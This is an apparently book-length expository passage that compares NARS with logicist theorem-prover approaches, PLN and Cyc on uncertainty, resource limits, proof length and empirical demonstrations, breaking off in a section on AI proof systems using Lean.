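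A Bayesian can reply that an agent that doesn't know the success rate can store a probability distribution over all possible rates instead of a single number. If every rate is equally probable at first, then after s successes in n cases, the probability that the next case succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This gives 10/12 for the first clinic in the original example and 301/1,002 for the second. The agent needs only the two counts to continue, and they contain the same information as a frequency and a confidence. The initial distribution also plays a role similar to k's, because it determines how quickly the first few cases change the agent's opinion.

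This answers the complaint about the clinics. Wang says one of his later papers shows that measuring the support for a belief takes two numbers, and a Bayesian of this kind can agree.

Bayesians can also handle evidence that is itself uncertain. Richard Jeffrey devised a rule for this, though he remarks in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that some definitions of "Bayesian" exclude him. Suppose someone sees a bird through fog and becomes 70% sure it is a penguin. They think penguins never fly and 95% of the other birds in the area do. Jeffrey's rule weights the two cases by their probabilities, so the probability that this bird flies is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.95, or about 0.29. However, the rule holds the 95% fixed, so it provides no way to revise that figure.

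A narrower form of Wang's objection still holds. A Bayesian can make any assumption open to revision by treating it as another unknown, but has to think of it first. Updating can never raise a probability of zero, and an agent that has never considered that the first clinic might be choosing its healthiest patients has no probability to update. Wang's machine has to accept input with any content, so its designers cannot list the possibilities in advance.

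NARS handles new concepts better than a Bayesian reasoner does, because a user can introduce a new term and NARS will start collecting evidence about it. It is no better at reconsidering old evidence. Suppose NARS has merged evidence from different clinics, and one turns out to have invented its ten patients. Those ten cases should be removed, but revision can only add evidence, and the merged belief's frequency and confidence do not show how much evidence came from each clinic. A Bayesian reasoner that had allowed for fraud from the start could make the correction exactly.

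This planning makes the Bayesian agent's probabilities coherent, meaning that they fit together, so the agent never believes that each of a thousand lottery tickets will win. But a complete distribution needs a probability for every possible combination of statements, and thirty yes-or-no statements have more than a billion combinations. Practical Bayesian systems avoid this by assuming that many of the statements are independent, which is the kind of assumption that leads NARS to a wrong answer about the lottery.

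### NARS and Probabilistic Logic Networks

Ben Goertzel and colleagues began developing Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) hoping to keep the best parts of NARS within probability theory. PLN gives each statement a strength, which is an estimated probability, and a confidence in that estimate. Unlike NARS, it also gives probabilities to terms. For example, the probability of "bird" is the chance that an object picked at random from the relevant context is a bird.

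In PLN, the result of a deduction depends on term probabilities, which measure how common each term is overall. Suppose that 60% of A are B, and 70% of B are C. NARS multiplies these to get 42%. PLN's usual formula also adds the share of A that are C without being B. It estimates this share from the term probabilities of B and C, assuming that A and C are independent within B. If half of all objects are B and half are C, the result is 54%. If half are B and 80% are C, the result is 78%.

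In *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, Goertzel (2024) argued that when term probabilities are very uncertain, PLN must rely on the statements alone, as NARS does, and simplified PLN's formulas accordingly. The paper compares the two systems using a single number for each conclusion, strength times confidence in PLN and frequency times confidence in NARS. Goertzel worked out one example each of deduction, induction and abduction by hand, with k = 0.5. The last column of the table repeats the NARS calculation with the deduction function given earlier and k = 1.

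| Rule | PLN | NARS in Goertzel's calculation | NARS with the functions above, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.127 |
| Induction | 0.302 | 0.301 | 0.201 |
| Abduction | 0.084 | 0.118 | 0.069 |

The close agreement in the first two rows depends on Goertzel's choices. The deduction formula he uses for NARS has a frequency of f₁f₂/(f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂) and a confidence of c₁c₂(f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂), which agrees with the function above only when both frequencies are 1. Multiplying the frequency by the confidence gives f₁f₂c₁c₂, the same result as the simplified version of PLN, so the match for deduction follows directly from the formulas. The match for induction requires k = 0.5, half the minimum that Wang's group allows. With k = 1, the induction results no longer match, though the abduction results are closer together.

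Goertzel also tried a second PLN formula for deduction, which assumes that concepts have a round shape in some feature space, and reported a lower product of 0.232. This looks like a slip, because the formula divides by the smaller of 1 and the sum of the two strengths. The strengths in the example add up to 1.3, so the divisor should be 1 and the product 0.302, the same as for the other formula.

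A more basic problem with the simplification is that it treats an unknown quantity as zero. When the term probabilities are unknown, Goertzel drops the part of the deduction formula that covers things that are A and C but not B. If the share of C among things that are not B could be anything from none to all, a natural estimate is half, which would give the conclusion in the example a strength of 62% instead of 42%.

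The product of frequency and confidence is also an odd basis for comparison, because it is zero both for a statement that NARS has refuted a thousand times and for one for which it has no evidence. NARS uses two numbers in order to distinguish these cases.

Goertzel calls the result exploratory and thinks PLN does not reduce to NARS. The two systems usually give very different answers when the term probabilities are well known. Goertzel also suspects that NARS may be "cryptically relying on its own independence-like assumptions", because its results are sometimes closer to the version of PLN that assumes independence. The penguin and lottery examples suggest that this is right.

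Term probabilities help when reasoning from a symptom to a disease. Suppose that Tom has a cough, that 90% of people with flu have a cough, and that 1% of all people have flu and 10% have a cough. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that someone with a cough has flu is 0.9 × 0.01/0.1, or 9%. PLN can make this calculation, using 1% and 10% as the term probabilities of flu and cough. In NARS, abduction from "Tom coughs" at (1.0, 0.9) and "people with flu cough" at (0.9, 0.9) gives "Tom has flu" a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.42.

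NARS could also learn from experience that only 9% of people who cough have flu. If this belief has a frequency of 0.09 and a confidence of 0.9, deduction gives "Tom has flu" a frequency of 0.09, which is correct, but a confidence of only 0.07, because the deduction function produces low confidence when a premise has a low frequency. This conclusion and the abductive one both depend on Tom's cough, so NARS cannot pool them. The choice rule selects the abductive conclusion because it has more positive and less negative evidence.

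If NARS instead stores the same fact as "people who cough do not have flu", at (0.91, 0.9), deduction gives "Tom does not have flu" a confidence of 0.74, and NARS chooses the right answer by a wide margin.

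## How each approach copes with limited time and memory

In the flu example, NARS reached the right answer about Tom only after combining the right two beliefs. A system with a million beliefs has about 500 billion pairs, so it cannot try them all. A theorem prover has the same difficulty with its premises. NARS spreads its time over many problems at once and never treats any of them as finished. The software from Bringsjord's group searches for a proof and stops if it hasn't found one by a preset time.

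### The working cycle of NARS

NARS sorts its memory into concepts. The concept for "robin" holds the beliefs and tasks that mention robins. A task is a question to answer, a goal to achieve or a new piece of knowledge to absorb. Since the main rules of NAL need two premises with a shared term, NARS can find both premises inside one concept.

Wang's *Computation and Intelligence in Problem Solving* divides the working cycle into seven steps.

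1. NARS moves new tasks from its input buffer to the concepts they mention, here "robin" and "animal".
2. It picks a concept, say "robin".
3. It picks a task from that concept, say the user's question.
4. It picks a belief from the same concept, say robin → bird.
5. It applies the inference rules that fit the pair. Here a backward rule produces a new question, whether birds are animals.
6. It adjusts the priorities of the concept, task and belief according to how useful the result was, and puts all three back.
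7. It puts the results into the input buffer as new tasks. If one of them is the best answer so far to a user's question, it reports that answer.

The system picks items at random, weighted by priority, so an item with a priority of 0.8 is twice as likely to be picked as one with 0.4. According to Wang and colleagues, priority combines an item's quality, its past usefulness and its relevance to the current situation.

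Each item also has a durability d between 0 and 1, and after t intervals its priority falls from u to u × dᵗ. Its share of processing time over its whole life is proportional to −u/ln d. For example, a user could give a minor but urgent question a priority of 1 and a durability of 0.4, and an important but less urgent question a priority of 0.3 and a durability of 0.8. The urgent question gets over three times as much processing time at first, but the important one gets more in total (1.34 against 1.09).

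Each store of concepts, tasks or beliefs in NARS has a fixed capacity. When a store is full, a new item pushes out the item with the lowest priority, which NARS then forgets completely. Some other items stay in memory but have such low priority that NARS hardly ever picks them.

### No final answer and no fixed cost

NARS reports an answer to a question as soon as it finds one, then keeps working on the question at a lower priority. It may later report a better answer that contradicts the first. It may also drop a question before finding any answer.

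Computer scientists already had "anytime algorithms", which keep improving an approximate answer until someone stops them. In *Case-by-Case Problem Solving*, Wang (2009) points out that an anytime algorithm given the same problem and the same amount of time should return the same result, but NARS may not, because every earlier task has changed its beliefs and priorities.

NARS treats each occurrence of a problem separately, even when the same problem comes up twice. Wang contrasts this with the usual approach to problems such as sorting, where a programmer writes one procedure that works for every possible list. Someone who needs to put 3, 2, 4 and 1 in order only has to deal with those four numbers. Since no algorithm fixes the sequence of processing cycles for a given problem, Wang concludes that computational complexity, which measures how the time or memory an algorithm needs grows with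 the size of the problem, "disappears" at the level of whole problems. A very hard question gradually loses priority and does not stop the system from working.

Solving problems case by case, as NARS does, does not make hard problems any easier. Complexity measures the time and memory needed by a method that is sure to succeed, and NARS has no fixed requirement because it does not guarantee success. NARS avoids paralysis, but so does any program that stops after ten seconds. Wang recommends case-by-case solving only when a system has no algorithm it can run with the time and memory available, and he accepts that the results are less predictable, repeatable and reliable.

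### How much depends on priorities

Suppose a proof in NARS needs one particular step. The right concept has 1% of the total priority among concepts, the right task has 10% of the priority within that concept, and the right belief has 5%. The chance of picking all three in one cycle is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05, or one in 20,000. If the belief had 0.5%, NARS would need 200,000 cycles on average for this step. Wang notes that a cycle can take roughly the same time however large the memory is, but a larger memory usually leaves each belief with a smaller share of the priority.

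Even with more time, NARS may never find a proof that it could build from its own beliefs. If a question's priority keeps fading while new tasks keep arriving, the expected number of times NARS picks it is finite. Theorem provers also rank formulas by how promising they look, but many regularly pick the one that has waited longest instead. With unlimited time and memory, a first-order prover designed this way will find a proof if one exists.

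No system has unlimited time, so losing that guarantee may matter less in practice than setting priorities badly. The priorities are hard to assess from outside because they depend on the system's whole history. The control mechanism that sets them is also unfinished, and in 2025 Wang named it as one of the two main subjects of current development.

### Provers with a stopwatch

Most of the questions that Bringsjord and colleagues want their agents to answer are undecidable. The group therefore borrows Herbert Simon's idea of "satisficing", or settling for a result that is good enough, and gives each search a time limit. None of the searches in its three 2024 case studies came close to the limit, so the studies provide no evidence about how well the agents cope when time runs out.

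*Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs* (2012) gives some evidence that stopping a proof search early is sensible. In its experiment with randomly generated first-order formulas, most of those that provers could settle took little time, and the number fell rapidly at longer runtimes. But the questions people care about are not random, and no computable time limit is long enough for every theorem. If there were one, a program could decide first-order logic by searching for a proof until the limit passed.

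When a deductive prover runs out of time, the agent misses a conclusion. In the group's inductive calculus, the agent may also draw a conclusion it should not. The weakest-link rule, for example, requires that the premises do not lead to a contradiction, but a program with a time limit can confirm only that it has not found one yet. If finding the contradiction would take ten seconds and the limit is five, a program that treats the premises as consistent may accept a conclusion that the rule forbids and that a faster computer would have rejected.

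### Shorter proofs in stronger logics

In the 1980s Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman argued that a more expressive language makes reasoning less tractable. They studied small languages for describing kinds of things. In one of them, a program can quickly determine whether one description is a special case of another. If a single construction is added to that language, no method can do this quickly in every case unless P = NP.

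Bringsjord accepted this trade-off for many years but now doubts that it applies to his group's systems, because of a theorem Gödel announced in 1936. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof. The theorem is that there is an infinite collection of statements, each of which second-order arithmetic can prove within some fixed number of steps. First-order arithmetic can also prove each of them, but no fixed number of steps is enough for them all. The same holds between second-order and third-order arithmetic, and so on for higher orders.

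George Boolos published a striking example in 1987. It has five premises, which are easiest to read as being about the numbers from 1 upwards:

- f(x, 1) = 2
- f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 2
- f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y))
- The number 1 has property D.
- If a number has property D, so does the next number.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has property D. The function grows extremely fast as x increases:

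| x | f(x, 3) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 16 |
| 4 | 65,536 |
| 5 | a tower of 65,536 twos (2 to the power 2 to the power 2 …) |

The obvious first-order proof goes from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and so on up to f(5, 5), and would take more steps than there are atoms in the universe. According to *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (2022), even the shortest proof in a standard first-order system is astronomically long, whereas a second-order proof takes a page or two.

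The short proof uses sets of numbers. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and the number after each of its members. For each x, Pₓ is the set of all y for which f(x, y) belongs to every inductive set.

1. P₁ is inductive, because f(1, 1) is 2 and each later value is the previous one plus 2.
2. If Pₓ is inductive, so is Pₓ₊₁. It contains 1, since f(x + 1, 1) is 2. If it contains y, then f(x + 1, y) belongs to every inductive set, including Pₓ. By the definition of Pₓ, f(x, f(x + 1, y)) then belongs to every inductive set as well. That number is f(x + 1, y + 1), so Pₓ₊₁ contains y + 1.
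3. Using step 2 four times shows that P₅ is inductive. It therefore contains 5, so f(5, 5) belongs to every inductive set. The numbers with property D form such a set.

The proof never has to count up to f(5, 5), but someone has to think of Pₓ, and the speedup theorem gives no method for doing that. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) reports that higher-order provers could not solve Boolos's problem unaided. Given definitions of "inductive" and of Pₓ, several provers found the intermediate steps themselves and completed a short proof. AI can now do more of this work. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) describes how logicians had a language model write a machine-checked proof that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem.

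Levesque and Brachman's claim is compatible with Gödel's because theirs concerns the computation needed to answer every question in a language, while his concerns the length of particular proofs. A stronger logic can contain a much shorter proof and also many more dead ends. If a prover has ten options at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to take a hundred steps. *Learning Ex Nihilo* reports that, in the group's dinner-party example, finding the first-order proof took about 0.1 milliseconds and the proofs about nested beliefs took about 9,000 times as long. These were proofs of different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

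The speedup also has more to do with axioms than with expressive language, so Gödel's theorem is a better argument for strong axioms than for a richer language. Boolos's short proof assumes that a formula such as the definition of Pₓ picks out a set. The axioms of first-order set theory also provide such sets, so a first-order prover could give much the same proof. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* reports that proofs become significantly shorter when PRA gains induction for formulas that begin with "there is a number such that", but that certain theories that also have second-order notation do not shorten them significantly further.

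### One question, two cutoffs

Suppose that both systems must determine whether a bird called Tweety is a goldfinch, a question adapted from an example by Wang. They have five premises:

1. Tweety is yellow.
2. Goldfinches are yellow.
3. Tweety is an American robin.
4. American robins are thrushes.
5. Thrushes are not goldfinches.

The last three premises prove in two steps that Tweety is a thrush and therefore not a goldfinch. In NARS, the first two also support an abduction, because Tweety and goldfinches share a property. Each premise has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, and k is 1. The table shows the case where NARS's priorities lead it to the premises about colour first.

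| Stopped after | NARS on "Tweety is a goldfinch" | ShadowProver |
|---|---|---|
| One step | Frequency 1, confidence 0.45 | No proof found |
| All the steps | Frequency 0.23, confidence 0.78 | Proof that Tweety is not a goldfinch |

In the second row, NARS has combined 0.81 units of evidence for the statement with about 2.7 units against it. If it had started with premises 3 and 4 instead, it would have had no answer after one step either.

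NARS's early answer is wrong, though its low confidence is a warning. ShadowProver doesn't give a wrong answer, but its result, "no proof found", gives the user nothing to act on. It could mean that the premises are insufficient or that the search was too short. The robot PERI.2 lacked sufficient premises when researchers filled its lab with fog. It could not see some of the clues to a puzzle, so it found no proof of where a piece belonged and could not solve it.

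An early guess helps a driver who must brake or keep going more than it helps a pharmacist who can wait for the full answer. A logicist agent could make early guesses too. If somebody had told an agent using the inductive calculus that Tweety was a goldfinch, it would have believed this at level 1, "more likely than not", and the later proof would have defeated that belief.

### The frame problem

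Painting a block changes its colour but not its position. A program that reasons in first-order logic needs both facts, or it cannot prove that the block has not moved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, describing M actions and N properties takes almost M × N statements about what does not change, which is nearly a thousand for 20 actions and 50 properties.

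Logicists usually replace these statements with a default rule, the "common sense law of inertia", by which things stay the same unless there is evidence that they have changed. The puzzle about Fred and the loaded gun showed how such rules can go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, continuous change and indirect effects. DCEC inherits a form of inertia from the event calculus.

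Philosophers often use "the frame problem" for a broader difficulty, also called the relevance problem, of how a system can find the beliefs that matter in a new situation without checking all of them. In 2012 Yingjin Xu and Wang argued that NARS offers a "package solution" to both problems because it is designed to work with limited knowledge and time. When someone paints a block, NARS raises the priority of concepts such as "block" and "paint". It leaves its beliefs about the weather alone without needing a statement that paint does not affect the weather.

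This explains how NARS avoids checking everything, but not how it finds the belief it needs. Suppose a monitor's power cable fails, and NARS knows that the kettle has the same kind of cable. Both facts are in the concept "cable", so one inference could connect them. But the fact about the kettle has never been useful, so its priority is probably low, and NARS may already have deleted it. Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, argues that several proposed solutions based on heuristics (rules of thumb) fail to address an important aspect of the problem. Priority is also a heuristic. It replaces the question of what is relevant with the question of how to set priorities, which is easier to program but still unanswered.

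### Do limited resources count against axioms?

Wang's case against axioms rests on both insufficient knowledge and insufficient resources, but only insufficient knowledge is a good reason to avoid axioms. If new evidence may contradict a belief, a system should be able to revise it. Lack of time instead forces a system to draw conclusions from only part of what it knows, which makes its default conclusions less secure. For example, it may conclude that Tweety flies because it has not yet reached its belief that Tweety is a penguin. Deduction is monotonic, so premises that a prover skipped cannot undo a finished proof. With less time, a prover finds fewer theorems, but those it finds are just as reliable.

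Axioms can save time. A reasoner that treats Peano arithmetic as settled never has to reconsider whether zero is the successor of some number, and stronger axioms can make proofs far shorter. NARS, by contrast, could forget a Peano axiom that it rarely used.

Limited resources count against theories that leave out the time and memory inference takes, such as DCEC, which assumes that agents know everything that follows from what they know. But an axiomatic system can take these limits into account. *Goedel Machines* describes a program with axioms about its own hardware and code. The program rewrites part of itself only after proving that making the change now is better than continuing to search for a better one. If it can't complete the proof within its time and memory, it has to forgo the improvement, even if the new code would have worked well. This is a serious handicap, because programmers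 can often test in minutes a change that would take them months to prove correct.

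## What the two kinds of system have been shown to do

Researchers in both traditions have working software, but they have tested it on very different tasks. NARS researchers have mostly borrowed experiments from animal psychology, in which the system learns by trial and error. Bringsjord's group has applied its theorem provers to a puzzle and a simulated emergency. The logicist tradition also includes Cyc, a forty-year attempt to write down common sense by hand.

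### Learning from rewards

In *Machine Psychology*, Johansson (2024) tested OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), a version of NARS built for robots and other practical uses. The experiments were about operant conditioning, the kind of learning that leads a rat to press a lever for food. On each trial, ONA received a goal, G, and a few statements, such as "A1 is on the left" and "A2 is on the right". It could respond "left" or "right". During training, ONA was then told that G had happened if its response was correct, or that G had not happened if it was wrong. ONA mostly guessed at first because Johansson set the initial chance of a random response at 90%.

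Trials came in blocks of twelve. ONA received no feedback in the tests.

| Task | What ONA had to learn | Training | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple discrimination | Choose the side where A1 is | 3 blocks | 100% |
| Reversal | Choose A1's side, then switch to A2's side | 4 blocks for each rule | 100%, then 91.7% after the switch |
| Conditional discrimination | Choose B1 if the sample is A1, and B2 if it is A2 | 6 blocks | 100% |

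After a success, ONA forms a hypothesis such as "if A1 is on the left and I respond left, G follows". Later trials add evidence for or against it. In one of Johansson's examples, a hypothesis had a frequency of 0.98 and a confidence of 0.41 when the task's rule changed. ONA then used its revision rule to add the evidence from a single failure, which had a confidence of 0.19. This lowered the hypothesis's frequency to 0.74 and raised its confidence to 0.48. After enough failures, ONA went back to guessing and found the new rule.

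ONA was slower to relearn than to learn. It got every trial right after two blocks with the first rule, but only 75% in the fourth block after the switch. Pooling evidence has this drawback because old successes still count after the world has changed.

In the third task, ONA at first preferred hypotheses that were too simple. After one success, its hypothesis that mentioned both the sample and the position of B1 had a confidence of 0.15, while the one that mentioned only the position of B1 had a confidence of 0.21. ONA acted on whichever had more confidence. The simple hypotheses then led to mistakes and lost support, and ONA began acting on the full ones.

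These tasks are very small. The conditional task has only four possible arrangements, and ONA trained on all of them, so the test measured its memory of them. A short program that repeated its last successful response to each arrangement, and switched after a failure, would make at most four mistakes. Johansson did not compare ONA with such a program. Johansson also switched off the rules for reasoning about statements like robin → bird, so the study left out much of what is distinctive about NARS.

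### "Same" and "opposite"

The short program would be useless on a new arrangement. Johansson and Hammer review three other studies, which tested ONA on new cases.

In the first, ONA learned to pick the option that matched a green or blue sample. It then matched red and yellow samples without a mistake. It had formed a rule with a variable for the feature: if the sample and the left-hand option share any feature, choosing left achieves the goal.

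The second study used two pairs of symbols. The correct response was 1 for A1 and B1, and 2 for A2 and B2. The researchers then retrained ONA on only the A symbols, changing the correct response to 3 for A1 and 4 for A2. When they tested it on the B symbols with the new responses, ONA chose 3 for B1 and 4 for B2 every time. It had treated the members of each pair as interchangeable, as people often do. But it could as reasonably have concluded that A1 and B1 no longer belonged together. Its average confidence that the paired symbols were equivalent was only about 0.54.

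The last study used two cues, SAME and OPPOSITE. ONA first used one set of symbols to learn how the cues work, including that the opposite of an opposite is the same. It then learned that a new symbol, A1, is the same as B1 and C1 and the opposite of B2 and C2. In the test, it had to relate the B symbols to the C symbols, which it had never seen paired. It got every relation right, including that B1 and C2 are opposites. Guessing would have scored 50%.

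This is the best evidence so far that NARS can apply a learned relation to unfamiliar things. However, the researchers added a mechanism for spotting equivalent symbols for the second study, and a mechanism for naming relations, with extra rules for combining them, for the third. The results depended partly on those extra rules, so Johansson and Hammer go too far when they conclude that abstract reasoning can emerge through learning "rather than requiring task-specific architectures or pre-programmed symbolic knowledge".

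No task used more than six stimuli, and ONA received them all as ready-made symbols. The review also sometimes differs from the 2024 paper. It gives six trials per block instead of twelve, and it says ONA handled new combinations in the conditional task, although the original experiment did not test any. All four studies come from Johansson, Hammer and their colleague Tony Lofthouse. The review invites other researchers to try the same tasks but cites no outside group that has repeated them.

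### Problems in English

Testing NARS on ordinary language requires translating the language into Narsese first. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) provides 1,000 reasoning problems for this purpose, each written in English, in first-order logic and as a Narsese program. In one problem, the premises are that Jasiah values creativity and loves drawings, and that anyone who does both is artistic. The question is whether Jasiah is not innovative. The possible answers are "true", "false" and "uncertain", and the correct one is "uncertain" because the premises don't settle the question.

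| Difficulty | Steps needed | Training problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1–2 | 300 | 100 |
| Medium | 3–5 | 250 | 50 |
| Hard | 6–9 | 250 | 50 |

The problems come from ProverQA, a collection built using a language model for the wording and a theorem prover for the logic. A compiler translates the first-order logic version into Narsese, and ONA runs for 20 cycles before it answers. A frequency of at least 0.5 counts as "true" and one of at most 0.05 as "false". Anything in between, or no answer, counts as "uncertain".

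Gabriel and Wang kept a problem only if ONA got it right. ONA's score on the supplied programs is therefore 100% by construction, and they do not report how many problems they threw out. The filter may well have removed the cases where NARS reasons least like a theorem prover. The scoring ignores confidence, so a weak abductive guess with a frequency of 1, such as "Tweety is a goldfinch", would count as "true", and the problem would have been dropped if the correct answer was "uncertain".

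The compiler also changes some meanings, as the paper acknowledges. It turns "if A, then B or C" into two separate rules, "if A, then B" and "if A, then C". A program that had learned that a tossed coin lands heads or tails would conclude that it lands both ways.

The benchmark is meant to test whether language models can write Narsese that gives the right answer when ONA runs it. The paper reports no scores for this task. Gabriel and Wang trained Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, to pick an answer directly from the English, without writing Narsese or using NARS. They call the results encouraging but give no figures.

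### NARS with other software

In applied projects, other programs usually handle perception or language. Hammer, Wang and colleagues worked with Cisco on a 2020 system for detecting unusual events in street scenes. A neural network found and tracked the pedestrians and vehicles, and the researchers supplied some basic concepts. NARS then used what usually moved through each part of the scene to learn what kind of area it was.

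ONA has also controlled a robot with a camera and touch sensors. According to Johansson and Hammer, the robot carried on without reprogramming when a bottle tipped over or a person moved it. Here too, separate software must first convert the sensor data into statements ONA can use. In the NARS-GPT project, a language model handles the conversation while NARS keeps long-term knowledge and reasons with it.

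It is hard to tell from such projects how much NARS contributes. One way to check would be to replace NARS with a few ordinary rules, keep everything else the same, and measure how much worse the system performs.

### A robot and a puzzle

The logicists' robot PERI.2 plays Meta-Forms, a puzzle game in which picture clues restrict where nine pieces can go on a board of nine squares. The pieces are a circle, a square and a triangle, each in red, blue and yellow. The game is part of Bringsjord and colleagues' plan for PERI.2 to go through school grade by grade, at least to the end of high school.

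In one reported puzzle, PERI.2 used its cameras to read a clue that left four possible places for the blue square. ShadowProver found a long proof that ruled out three of them, and a robot hand then put the piece in the fourth.

This puzzle is easy for a computer, though Bringsjord and colleagues call it non-trivial even for adults. Nine pieces fit on nine squares in 362,880 ways, and an ordinary program could check all of them against the clues almost at once. It is harder to connect the camera to the proof and the proof to the hand, as this system does, and the process leaves a record that anyone can inspect. The paper gives no success rate over repeated attempts.

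When fog hid three of the clues, PERI.2 had no proof and was right not to guess, since the clues it could see were not enough to determine where the pieces went. But a robot that coped well with fog would have moved closer to the clues, or waited and looked again.

### Bomb or car engine?

The group's other demonstration with compromised perception is a simulation. Two people are working on an unknown device in a building, in an area with a history of terrorist training. Three agents investigate: a high-flying drone, a low-flying drone with a camera, and a ground vehicle with radar that works through walls. They run on ARCADIA, a computer model of human attention and perception that selects one item at a time to focus on. A fourth agent, the adjudicator, receives their reports and reasons about them with ShadowAdjudicator.

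| Report | Adjudicator's belief that there is a threat |
|---|---|
| The high drone sees only the building. | Counterbalanced (0) |
| A dust storm blocks the low drone's camera. | Counterbalanced (0) |
| The radar detects two men around a device. | More likely than not (1) |
| The dust clears and the camera shows a car engine. | Unlikely (−2) |

The beliefs change sensibly as the reports arrive, but their exact levels depend on weights that the researchers chose. Perception normally supports a belief at level 4. The adjudicator's rules multiply that by a quarter for the radar, which gives 1, and by a half for the low drone, which gives 2 in favour of there being no threat. If the radar's weight had also been a half, the two reports would have tied.

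The researchers also supplied the knowledge that made two men and a device look like a threat, and they fixed the agents' movements in advance. So the simulation illustrates well how the calculus combines reports, but we can't use it to estimate how often the adjudicator would be right about a real building.

### Cyc

Neither of those demonstrations needed much common sense. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, was an attempt to encode all of common sense in a computer. His team wanted to include facts too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table (Lenat, 1995).

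It is easy to leave something out of a knowledge base. Cyc once concluded that a melted bronze statue was still a statue. Its knowledge base included the fact that bronze is still bronze when it melts, but nobody had thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape.

*Cyc*, Liu's 2025 obituary for the project, estimates that it produced 30 million rules and took 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years. Cyc never reached two of Lenat's goals. He expected it to start learning for itself by reading in the mid-1990s, once people had entered enough knowledge by hand. In 2001 he hoped that members of the public would help it reach 100 million assertions by 2007, about as many things as a typical person knows.

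Cyc's designers also had to give up some of the simplicity of classical logic. Many of its assertions hold only by default, and they are divided into thousands of contexts that need not agree with one another. Cyc's most general reasoning program was so slow that the whole system ran faster without it. The developers switched it off for good in 2010 and relied on more than a thousand specialised ones. This casts doubt on the idea that a rich logic and one general prover will be enough for everyday reasoning. It fits Levesque and Brachman's warning about expressive languages much better than it fits Bringsjord's optimism about short proofs.

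The project did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could ask for "patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation) and see the reasoning behind each match. Lenat later said that the clinic's system had needed about 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions it used to answer questions were already in Cyc. If so, knowledge entered for one purpose was useful for another, as the project intended.

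Liu is unimpressed because Cyc's known commercial uses look like what ordinary expert systems and databases already do. Cyc also never took part in public benchmarks, so outsiders cannot check whether its common sense made a difference. This secrecy weakens the case for Cyc more than the case against it, because after forty years it was up to Cyc's makers to show what it could do.

Others still agree with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge about the world. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, shares this view but asks how best to encode that knowledge. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) reports on a workshop where more than 50 researchers discussed building a successor to Lenat's Cyc. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues want open modules that engineers could install as easily as any other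 software, with a record of where each piece of knowledge came from. Users would include robots that plan and programs that detect false claims.

In 1995 Lenat asked how far people would get without Cyc's common sense, and Chaudhri and colleagues say that nobody has conclusively answered him. Yet they credit neural networks, among other methods, with much of the progress on jobs that Cyc was meant to help with, such as translation and understanding speech. On those jobs, people seem to have got very far without Cyc's common sense. Cyc's history is mainly evidence against typing in all the knowledge by hand. A collection of checked knowledge could still be valuable where errors are expensive, as in their example of calculating income tax.

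### How the records compare

The amount of hand-coding varies a great deal, and so does what was left for the system to do.

| System | What people supplied | What the system worked out |
|---|---|---|
| ONA in the conditioning studies | Symbols, a goal, possible responses and, later, extra mechanisms | Which response achieves the goal, and some untrained relations |
| PERI.2 | The game's rules and software for reading clues | Where the pieces go |
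| The adjudicator with ARCADIA | Weights, rules about threats and the agents' movements | How likely a threat is after each report |
| Cyc | Millions of facts and rules | Answers to questions, with reasons |

ONA learned the most from its own experience, but its environments were by far the simplest. Cyc had the broadest knowledge but acquired very little of it by itself.

All of them are tiny compared with current AI models. Even Phi-2, which was small when Microsoft released it in 2023, has 2.7 billion parameters, or 90 for every rule in Cyc. A parameter holds far less than a rule, so the ratio is only a rough indication of scale. The difference in range is clearer, since large language models learn from trillions of words and can discuss almost any subject in plain English, whereas the experiments with ONA and PERI.2 involved a few symbols or pieces. Lack of money explains some of this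 for NARS and Bringsjord's systems, which come from small academic groups, but not for Cyc.

None of these studies gave a NARS system and a logicist system the same task. The comparison based on Peano arithmetic was a proof sketch about the two designs and did not require running either program.

ProverQA would be a reasonable first test, using its original problems and not just the ones ONA answered correctly, but its answers come from a theorem prover, which favours the logicists. Johansson's reversal task favours NARS, because DCEC has no rule for learning from rewards. Meta-Forms in fog might suit both. A player can prove where the pieces go when every clue is visible, but has to decide whether to guess when some are hidden. The scoring could reward correct placements, penalise wrong ones and give nothing for an empty square. Halfway through, the organisers could change the meaning of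 one of the clue symbols without announcing it.

Both systems would need the same camera software, computer and time limit, and each team would have to declare how many rules it had written beforehand. Someone outside both teams should run the test many times. A language model and a simple search program should play too, since either might beat both systems.

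## What AI systems that write machine-checked proofs show

In mathematics, AI systems have gone far beyond anything NARS or the cognitive calculi have done. In November 2026 they proved the Riemann hypothesis and determined the exponent of matrix multiplication, and computers checked both proofs. These systems combine a neural network that learned from data with a proof checker whose axioms never change, so both logicists and supporters of non-axiomatic approaches can find support in them.

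### Propose and check

Most of these systems use Lean, a language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. The process works like this:

1. Someone states a theorem in Lean.
2. A trained model writes a proposed proof, often as a series of short commands such as "use induction on n".
3. Lean expands the commands into a complete proof that spells out every step.
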